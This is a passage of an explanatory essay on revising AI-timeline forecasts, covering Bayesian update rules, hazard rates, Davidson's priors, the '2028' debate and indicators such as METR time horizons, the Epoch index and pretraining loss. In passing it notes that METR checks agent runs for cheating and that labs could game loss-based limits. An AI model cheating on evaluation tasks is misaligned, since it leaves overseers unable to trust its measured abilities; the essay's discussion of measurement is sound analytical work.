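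### Predictable revisions

A good forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of the next revision, though people often think the rule forbids this. The rule only requires that the forecast they expect to hold after the revision, on average, equals their current one. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They can be 99% sure that their probability is about to rise to 100%. They shouldn't move to 100% now, because there is a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, and 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% is 99%.

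Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, makes the same point against a post in which Yudkowsky mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". In January 2022, forecasters on Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Anyone who agreed with them presumably thought that most of the evidence so far favoured Macron, and should have expected the next piece to favour him too. In Lewis's illustration, good news for Macron raises the forecast from 60% to 63%, and bad news, which is more surprising, lowers it to 54%. The expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely as bad. A series of such forecasts would often climb steadily without the forecaster having made a mistake.

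People should expect evidence to move them towards the truth, and so towards whatever they already think is probably true. In an example from Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, two rival models start at 50% each. After the data comes in, the first model's probability will average 60% if that model is correct and 40% if the second is. The forecaster doesn't know which is correct, so the overall average stays at 50%.

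Raising a forecast straight to the level it will probably reach later is a mistake, though it can look like skill. Lewis imagines ten questions on which a well-calibrated crowd says 90%, while one person says 99%. Nine of the events happen, and on those questions the crowd drifts up towards the bold forecaster, who seems to have seen it coming. But the miss on the tenth question leaves the bold forecaster with a worse Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, at 0.196 against the crowd's 0.180. The crowd has similarly moved towards people who held early AI timelines before they were popular. That is some evidence in their favour, but it would also have happened if they had merely been overconfident about something likely.

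### How far a forecast can be expected to rise

Forecasters can often predict the direction of an update, but the rule limits how large an update they can expect. A probability should have at most a 1-in-*x* chance of ever growing *x*-fold.

To see why, let *p* be today's probability and *q* the chance that it ever reaches *x* times *p*. Imagine that the forecaster stops revising as soon as it does. The final forecasts still have to average *p*. In a fraction *q* of cases the final forecast is at least *xp*, and in the rest it can't be below zero, so the average is at least *q* × *xp*. That gives

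*q* × *xp* ≤ *p*, and therefore *q* ≤ 1/*x*.

Someone at 1% should give themselves at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%. In the November debate, Erdil put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, so he should see at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 50%, a level Kokotajlo had already passed. The same bound applies to people who are nearly certain. Someone at 99% should see at most a 10% chance of ever dropping to 90%, because that drop would multiply their probability of being wrong by ten, from 1% to 10%.

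The bound is most useful against people who say they will take a possibility seriously once some authority does. Carlsmith's example is a sceptic who puts the probability of doom below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. If such a paper would raise the sceptic's estimate above 1%, they must think there is less than a 10% chance that one will ever appear. If they think it more likely than that, their current estimate is too low. An official who dismisses early timelines until the national academies endorse them should likewise estimate how likely that endorsement is and how far it would move their forecast.

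One big jump doesn't prove that a forecaster reasons badly, since one-in-ten events do happen. Forecasters also shouldn't keep a bad number just to look consistent. In 2021, Carlsmith should have given at most a 50% chance to later doubling his estimate, and he suspects that the 2021 estimate was simply wrong. He thinks it is best in such cases to say "oops" and move to the better number at once.

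### When worry should rise before it falls

If people should usually expect to move towards what they already believe, then someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should expect to become less worried. Katja Grace gave Carlsmith a possible exception. Someone in a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill them. Their risk of death is therefore 80% × 10%, or 8%.

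At the one-mile mark, there is an 80% chance that they will see no sign, in which case their risk will be 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign, in which case it will be zero. The average is still 8%. So they should expect to become more worried, even though they will still think that what they fear probably won't happen.

This works only because the person learns whether there is a waterfall before learning whether it is deadly. If they could instead hear the roar of a large waterfall from the one-mile mark, they should expect relief there. Their risk would have a 92% chance of falling to zero, either because they see the sign or because they hear no roar, and an 8% chance of rising to 100%.

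Many people's views about AI resemble the river example. They think AGI is likely within a few decades and carries a small risk of catastrophe, and they doubt that anyone will be able to rule the catastrophe out beforehand. They should expect to grow more worried as AGI gets closer, then less worried if it arrives and nothing terrible happens. This follows only if they believe that evidence about the danger will come late. Someone who thinks the danger is small, but expects experiments on current models to show how dangerous later ones will be, should usually expect those experiments to be reassuring. Carlsmith thinks that some of the evidence will come early and that people should look hard for it.

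The size of the rise matters too. The missing sign justifies raising the forecast from 8% to 10%. A passenger who jumps to 50% has overreacted, because they already expected to see no sign on this stretch of river.

### When nothing happens

Every forecast that something will happen "by the end of 2028" needs revising as time passes without the event, even if no other news arrives. Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster gives some milestone a 20% chance of arriving in each of the next three years and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. If 2026 passes without it, they remove that year's 20% and divide each remaining probability by 80%.

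| Forecast made | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| End of 2026, no event | – | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| End of 2027, no event | – | – | 33% | 67% |

The chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 falls from 60% to 50% and then to 33%. Meanwhile the hazard rate, which is the chance that it arrives in the coming year given that it hasn't already, rises from 20% to 25% and then to 33%. A critic can fairly say that the expected date keeps slipping, but here the slippage follows directly from the original forecast.

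The table assumes that the only news is that the milestone has not been reached. There was plenty of other news in 2026, and the AI Futures Project ended the year with earlier dates.

How much an uneventful period should change a forecast depends on the question. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes questions about whether something will happen *by* a date from questions about whether it will happen *on* a date. An uneventful period lowers the first kind of forecast but doesn't affect the second, such as a forecast of who will win an election on a fixed day. If the question is whether one event will come before another (a SAR before a treaty that halts development, say), the passage of time could raise or lower the forecast.

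For "by" questions the simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. If *q* is the chance of the event by the deadline, and a fraction *f* of the time is left, the forecast should have fallen to

1 − (1 − *q*)^*f*.

A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance of happening within four years should lower that to 29% if it hasn't happened after two years, and to 16% if it hasn't happened after three. They can draw the whole curve on the first day and follow it until they get other evidence.

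Some hazards rise over the forecast period. The post's example is a forecast that India would have at least 200 nuclear warheads at the end of 2023, when an estimate from 2021 had put the number at 160. India would have to build the 161st before the 200th, so a few quiet months would mean very little at the start of the period and a lot near the end. AI milestones are often like this. A lab will probably have an Automated Coder before it has a SAR, so the absence of a SAR is very weak evidence in a year when nobody expects even the coder. More detailed modelling may not add much, though. The post also describes an elaborate hazard rate for Vladimir Putin losing power by 2030, with separate terms for illness and coups, which gave nearly the same curve as a constant rate would.

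Over short periods the revisions are tiny. A commenter on *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* imagines someone who gives doom a 50% probability, spread evenly over the next ten years. A quiet week should lower that forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can feel a change that small, which is a reason to recalculate the forecast every few months instead of waiting until it feels different.

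### Seventy years of failure and four years of scaling

AI researchers have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) since a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Sceptics sometimes argue that this long record of failure is a reason to expect more failure. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) worked out how strong a reason it is by imagining somebody who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only how much effort the field was making and that AGI had not yet arrived.

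The traditional tool is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failed years by 2020, that is 1 in 66, which implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the very first year and 91% within ten, and no sensible person in 1956 should have believed that. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose a starting point:

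chance of AGI next year = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*).

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success in the first year of trying, *n* is the number of failed years since, and *v* measures how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. Davidson calls *v* the number of virtual successes because it works like successes imagined before the trials began. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example that starts at 1 in 100. After 100 years of failure, the chance falls to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10.

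Davidson looked at how long other ambitious technologies had taken and settled on a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, with *v* equal to 1. By the end of 2026, after 70 years of failure, the annual chance is 1 in 370. Another year of failure lowers it to 1 in 371. Halving the original estimate would take 300 years of failure.

So the long record of failure is weak evidence. On these assumptions, Davidson gets a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by growth in research effort or computing power gives higher probabilities, and his weighted average is about 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%. The failures since 1956 can't justify a forecast far below 5%. Someone with such a forecast would need to have believed, before the field began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

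These figures are a starting point, to be combined with other evidence. As Davidson says, they leave out any evidence of how close current systems are to AGI. For most forecasters in 2026, that evidence matters far more than the passage of time.

A forecast based on a scaling trend responds to quiet years very differently from Davidson's formula. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that scaling up current methods will produce a SAR, with 15% on each year from 2027 to 2030, after which the money for ever-larger training runs gives out. They put the other 40% on methods nobody has found yet, at 2% a year for the following twenty years. If no SAR arrives, their chance for the coming year rises from 15% to 18%, 21% and 27%, then drops to 5% in 2031. Their confidence that scaling is enough falls from 60% to 53%, 43%, 27% and zero. Under Davidson's formula, the annual chance would barely have moved,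 from 1 in 370 to 1 in 374.

This forecaster's claim can fail by a known date, which is a virtue. It also means that the quiet years from 2027 to 2029 should make them more watchful about the year ahead, even as they lose confidence in the theory. Doing both is hard, and it can look like stubbornness to others.

### The argument over 2028

In mid-2025 the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people worried about AI doom should stop and seriously reconsider if the situation in January 2028 felt basically the same as it did at the time of writing. The author compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price, which an investor gives in advance because it is hard to think clearly while losing money. The author suspected that emotional distress drove much of the alarm, and predicted that in 2028 people would say that timelines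 had turned out a little longer but AGI was still just around the corner.

Oliver Habryka, an early commenter, objected to the date. Most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so by his estimate the proposed test made no sense for about 80% of the forecasts on record. For those people, a quiet 2027 would be roughly what they had predicted. Another commenter said that under their models, futures where AI led to doom and futures where it fizzled out looked much the same until 2028. For that person, the likelihood ratio of a quiet few years is close to 1, so they should hardly change their forecast.

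The post's reasonable answer was that if four-fifths of the forecasts could not be tested before 2028, people could spend years frightened by predictions that nothing could yet contradict. Could the forecasters name any evidence that would count sooner?

Some of them could. One commenter gave an 80% chance that large language models trained with reinforcement learning would scale to superintelligence, and said they would drop to 70% if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027. Since seeing such a paper couldn't raise their forecast above 100%, the averaging rule implies that they must have thought there was at least a one-in-three chance of seeing one. AI has since helped to settle the 87-year-old mathematical problem mentioned earlier, which arguably meets the condition, so they should now be somewhat above 80%.

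Others tied their date to computing power. One expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by around 2030 unless transformative AI arrived first, and thought 2032 or 2034 would be a more sensible checkpoint. Another pointed out that earlier signs would include whether companies in 2027 and 2028 were committing to the next, much larger generation of training sites. A commenter in the same discussion wanted the plan to depend on the forecast, so that people who expect the world to end in 2027 would commit to relaxing in 2028, while those who expect it in 2030 or later would take a break in 2026 and then carry on working.

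With thirteen months to go, the post's condition looks unlikely to hold. The author admitted not knowing how to define "basically like it does today", but since mid-2025 a near-doubling in the rate of progress at a leading lab has been measured, and Anthropic has told investors that it crossed its own threshold for automated research. The author also said in the comments that things would probably look more and more dire whatever was really happening, and wanted a way to tell real deterioration from a community frightening itself. Measurements like METR's help with that, because AI models' benchmark scores don't depend on how frightened people are.

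Even if 2028 had turned out quiet, it would have been evidence mainly about timing. As one commenter noted, a few slow years provide very little evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes. A plan for revising forecasts therefore has to specify which forecast each observation will change.

### Writing the revisions down

The practical version of all this is a short list, made before the evidence arrives. For each thing that might happen, the forecaster writes down how likely it is and what the forecast will become. Here is one for someone who gives a 40% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 and is waiting for the next outside measurement of the pace of research at a leading lab:

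| Result | Chance of this result | Planned forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly faster than last time | 30% | 60% |
| About the same | 50% | 38% |
| Clearly slower | 20% | 15% |

The planned forecasts, weighted by the chance of each result, average 40%, so the plan is consistent. People's first attempts are often inconsistent. If the forecaster had written 60%, 45% and 30%, the average would have been 46.5%. Either those planned forecasts would be too high or today's forecast would be too low, and it is much easier to work out which before the result comes in.

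*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, an October 2023 LessWrong post prompted by Carlsmith's essay, lists for each topic what the author expected, what would violate that expectation, and how much they should then change their mind. They expected Google's forthcoming Gemini model to be about as good as GPT-4. A substantially better model would make them slightly more confident in short timelines, and a substantially worse one would move them slightly towards longer ones. They gave a 65% chance of significant AI interference in the 2024 US elections, but decided beforehand that such interference should hardly affect their view of AI development, since everyone already knew the technology could do it. If AI agents were still as poor at the end of 2024 as in 2023, that would be only a slight reason to expect longer timelines, because it would reveal little about agents one or two generations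 later.

Deciding beforehand what to ignore may be the most useful part, because a scandal in the middle of an election campaign would have felt like important evidence. The list's weakness is that it describes most revisions as "slight" or "medium" instead of giving numbers, so no one can check that they average out.

The author also warned that election interference might happen in an unforeseen way that made it very informative, and that having promised to ignore it could make it harder to respond properly. A list made in mid-2025 would probably not have included a company admitting in its stock-market filings that it had crossed a safety threshold. A forecaster can add a row for "something I haven't thought of", with a probability and a wide range of possible forecasts. That at least keeps the plan from implying that the listed results are the only possible ones.

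Gut reactions are harder to plan for. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first used one of the new models of 2023. He thinks this was mostly a failure to absorb what he already believed, much as people know they will die but feel it only when a doctor shows them the scans. If so, his forecast should have accounted for the reaction from the start. But sometimes firsthand experience does teach people something they couldn't have put into words. *Superconditioning* (2024), a philosophy paper, treats such cases as "opaque" learning, in which no proposition expresses what the person has learned. Building on work by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, it shows how to represent such a change of belief as if the person had applied Bayes's rule to an extra, idealised proposition, which they need never have considered. The theory can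 therefore include such learning, but forecasters can't list a proposition they have never considered. They can still write down a 20% chance that their forecast will be above 60% by next December for reasons they can't yet name, and the averaging rule applies to that as well.

When a forecaster's gut disagrees with the plan, deciding which to trust takes judgement. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will feel sure of a crash once they are on the plane, and they shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. But a soldier at the front understands something about casualties that a journalist with the correct figures may not. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more, whether that self finds a very capable AI more or less frightening than he expected. Familiarity can also mislead, since people quickly get used to machines that would have astonished them a few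 years earlier. A forecaster who departs from the plan should write the reason next to it at the time, so that a year later they can see whether the plan or the reaction was closer to the truth.

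## Choosing indicators that move before the outcome

Another outside report like METR's on Anthropic may take a long time to appear, and its information may be out of date by then. In the meantime, forecasters have to use numbers that appear more often. The most useful are leading indicators, which tend to move before the outcome of interest, while lagging indicators move after it. However, many numbers that move early are almost useless for forecasting.

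### Four tests

An indicator's value depends partly on how early it moves. Its delay includes both the time the number takes to react and the time someone takes to publish it. METR needs at least a week or two to test a model that is already public. A statistics office needs months to finalize a figure for economic output, which is itself slow to react.

An early signal also has to be more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 and someone who expects one in 2040 would probably both predict that AI companies will use more AI next year. If that happens, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and neither has much reason to change their forecast.

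Noise weakens even a well-chosen indicator, because a reading that could easily be off by half will fit both forecasts.

Finally, the indicator has to stay informative. Benchmarks saturate as the best models reach the ceiling. Developers also have more reason to game a score, by tuning their models for it, once customers, investors or regulators pay attention to it.

No indicator does well on all four tests. The clearest evidence comes too late. The indicators that move earliest are several steps removed from automated research, and each step is open to dispute.

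### How METR measures time horizons

Time horizon is probably the most widely quoted indicator of AI progress. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it starts by paying skilled people to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of the successful attempts (a geometric mean) becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check the runs for cheating. Last, METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

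chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as about 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, *b* is 1, and the curve gives the model a 94% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour task.

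The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, though people often take it to mean how long the AI can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a person would. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the success rate can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

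METR's first version, published in March 2025, had 170 tasks. Version 1.1, from January 2026, has 228, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR published the doubling times for both:

| Models released | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
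| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(The first row for version 1.1 borrows the old estimates for models from before 2023.)

The choices of period and tasks both matter a great deal. Revising the task set cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster who shortened a timeline because of the faster doubling time would have been reacting partly to the change in tasks.

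*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new version, attributes the recent growth in time horizons, roughly tenfold a year, to a temporary boost from labs moving computing power into reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and whatever works is reinforced. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of spending. The slowdown had not come by November 2026. Time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold a year, according to METR's newest figures as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

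### The ceiling

A time horizon estimate is reliable only if the model fails plenty of the tasks in the set. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader. But the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so the results put little limit on the upper end of the estimate. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

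The interval for Opus 4.6 covers a factor of 13, or nearly four doublings. At recent rates that is more than a year of progress, so a single reading can hardly separate a fast forecast from a slow one. Suppose one forecaster expects horizons to double every four months and another expects seven. Six months from now, their predictions will differ by 0.64 of a doubling. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a reading that lands exactly on the faster prediction has a likelihood ratio of

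e^(*d*²/2*s*²),

where *d* is the gap between the predictions and *s* is the typical error, both in doublings. For Opus 4.6, *s* was about 1, which gives a ratio of 1.2. After a full year the ratio would still be only 2.3. With a typical error of a quarter of a doubling, six months would be enough for a ratio of 27.

This is a little too pessimistic. METR's intervals account for how results might vary with an entirely different set of tasks, but models that attempt the same tasks are easier to compare with one another. A trend through a dozen models is also much steadier than a single point, though people react to the newest point.

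In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus argues that Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that METR would have plenty of room left if it required 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, which METR already publishes, but going much higher is difficult. METR says that a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

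The other remedy is to add longer tasks. METR added some in November 2026, and with them, by Faisal's account, GPT-6 Astra's horizon comes out at about a working week. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) nonetheless say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Timing three people on a month-long task takes three months of skilled work. Even in version 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

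### What the tasks leave out

Nathan Witkin, the measure's harshest critic, argues in *Against the METR graph* that it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, for two main reasons. First, the tasks are unrealistic, because a computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Second, the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample, which Witkin describes as METR's peers.

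METR largely agrees with Witkin about realism, and Witkin's list of differences comes from METR's own paper. METR says that its horizons describe what a new hire or contractor could do, not an experienced employee, and that agents do worse on messier work. In January 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa published a clarification of the measure's limits, which is listed in METR's *Notes*. Another note reports that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

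A biased human sample can distort METR's time horizons without distorting their trend. If the contractors took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That is quite possible, because people timed most of the short tasks but only estimated the length of most of the long ones.

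Witkin's complaint about realism is stronger, because AI is unusually good at work that a computer can check, which provides the clear signal of success that reinforcement learning needs. Redwood Research has found that horizons are far longer on easily checked tasks than on others. METR's November update included work that takes judgement, and models did much worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

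Naam compares benchmark time horizons with how agents perform inside AI companies. He estimates that agents doing real research work succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of the gap is expected because staff who know a project work faster than METR's contractors, perhaps up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

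For a forecast, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is five doublings, or about a year and a half at the recent pace, and a forecaster can add that delay to the forecast. Naam thinks the gap is growing because OpenAI's in-house horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. His evidence covers only five months, and his estimate for OpenAI includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. If he is right, though, extrapolating the benchmark will give dates that are too early, and the error will grow each year.

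### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that the difference between the two predicts how well the model will do on that benchmark. Exam boards use similar methods to compare pupils who sat different papers. The index is slow to saturate because when models reach the top score on one benchmark, harder ones still distinguish them.

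The drawback is that a point on the index has no natural meaning. As with IQ, the statistical model sets the spacing of the scale, so a rise from 140 to 150 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 150 to 160. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By Epoch's estimate, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since late 2024, which would mean a sevenfold increase in horizons each year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By the same rule, horizons would grow almost tenfold each year.

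This agrees fairly well with METR's trend, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both measures rely on tasks that a computer can score. If training on such tasks inflates one measure, it will probably inflate the other. Epoch AI found a hint of this when it checked whether progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It did on other measures but not on an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent training had not concentrated on that kind of problem.

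The index is also poor at showing why progress has sped up. After METR's report on Anthropic came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* broke the public scores down by company. The slope roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and for Anthropic's models in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing the research, because coding agents weren't good enough in 2024. So perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off boost a year later.

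METR had access to Anthropic's private data and judged that AI help probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The public scores fit all of these explanations. Only later scores would distinguish them, since a one-off boost should leave Anthropic on a new straight line, while AI that speeds up its own development could keep bending the line upwards. A forecaster might have to wait another year for a second bend to become clear.

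### Pretraining loss

An AI company first pretrains a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text, then teaches it to answer questions. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A loss of *L* means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−*L*). Loss should move earlier than any benchmark because a lab can measure it before the rest of the training.

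In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of model losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%, an increase that seems small given the progress from the first ChatGPT to original mathematics. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, but he expects more "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

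In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the recent rate, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but considers it possible because the sample of unseen text was small. One possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict. A model as good as GPT-4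 would then score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change of that size would hide much of the progress made between 2023 and 2025 and exaggerate the later acceleration. But it could not produce the steep fall since February unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The larger problem is that loss didn't reflect most of the progress in those years. Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Over that period METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours, mainly because of reasoning and better training after pretraining. Someone following only loss would have concluded that AI had stalled.

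The recent acceleration doesn't clearly favour short timelines either, because it has an ordinary explanation. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment and in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If the acceleration came from a backlog of research, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used it up, so the next two or three models should be more informative than the last few.

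Pachocki wants labs to use loss for more than forecasting. He proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that no lab would cross until it could monitor its models better. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing Anthropic's own curve, which also falls. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with basing a limit on it: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. The last two would also hurt forecasters. Labs now lower their loss because they want better models, but under a limit they would have a reason to keep their official loss high while improving their models in ways it doesn't measure.

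Comparing labs is difficult for now because each uses its own test text and tokenizer. Microsoft avoided this problem by getting OpenAI's permission to test one of its models on OpenAI's text, using the same tokenizer. Even if other labs never do this, a change in the slope of one lab's record is still useful evidence.

### Watching AI do research

Benchmarks and loss are indirect measures of how much AI research AI can do, but some measurements capture this directly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete, without help, the tasks its researchers actually give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so the October agents were more reliable on these tasks than the March agents were on tasks half as long.

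OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Its agents succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that serve models. If monitoring went from a tenth of the work to half of it, and the rest was all serving code, overall success would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. If researchers instead hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, the published figures would understate progress. A lab could settle this by reporting success on a fixed mix of tasks.

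Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports a poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred keeping the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. This is similar to the definition of an Automated Coder, though giving up one engineer is much easier than giving up all of them. The researchers still rated people above the agents on research taste. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of those working on pretraining described developing ideas together with the agent. A single shift from people having all the main ideas to having nearly all of them is weak evidence, but it is the kind of change that should precede a SAR, and few other indicators would detect it.

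In principle, a randomised trial is a better way to measure how much AI helps. METR ran one in early 2025, letting experienced open-source developers use AI on a random selection of their own tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. A follow-up with newer models suggested a speed-up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable now. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halves the time a developer needs for five tasks and doesn't help with another five, and the developer withholds the first five, the trial finds no effect. Others now run several agents at once, so the time spent on any one task is a poor measure of how much AI helps. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its data suggested. The trial stopped working because AI had become useful,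 but that doesn't tell us how large the speed-up was.

METR has also tried comparing costs. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI achieves more for the same money. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model improved speed by about 1.5%. The task is much closer to research than bug fixing is, and the measure has no obvious ceiling. But METR considers its estimate of the human costs very uncertain, and newer models have since come out.

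A group led by Princeton researchers ran the most demanding test, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The group gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions from two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their main budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found flaws, they mostly added caveats.

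The failures are weak evidence because there were only two papers, the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts, and the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. A success would be much stronger evidence, because it would have to overcome the reviewers' preference for their own approach, and because agents that can do open-ended research are hard to reconcile with a SAR in 2040. A forecaster could decide now to make a large upward revision if agents pass such a test and a small downward one if they fail again.

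### Revenue, jobs and interest rates

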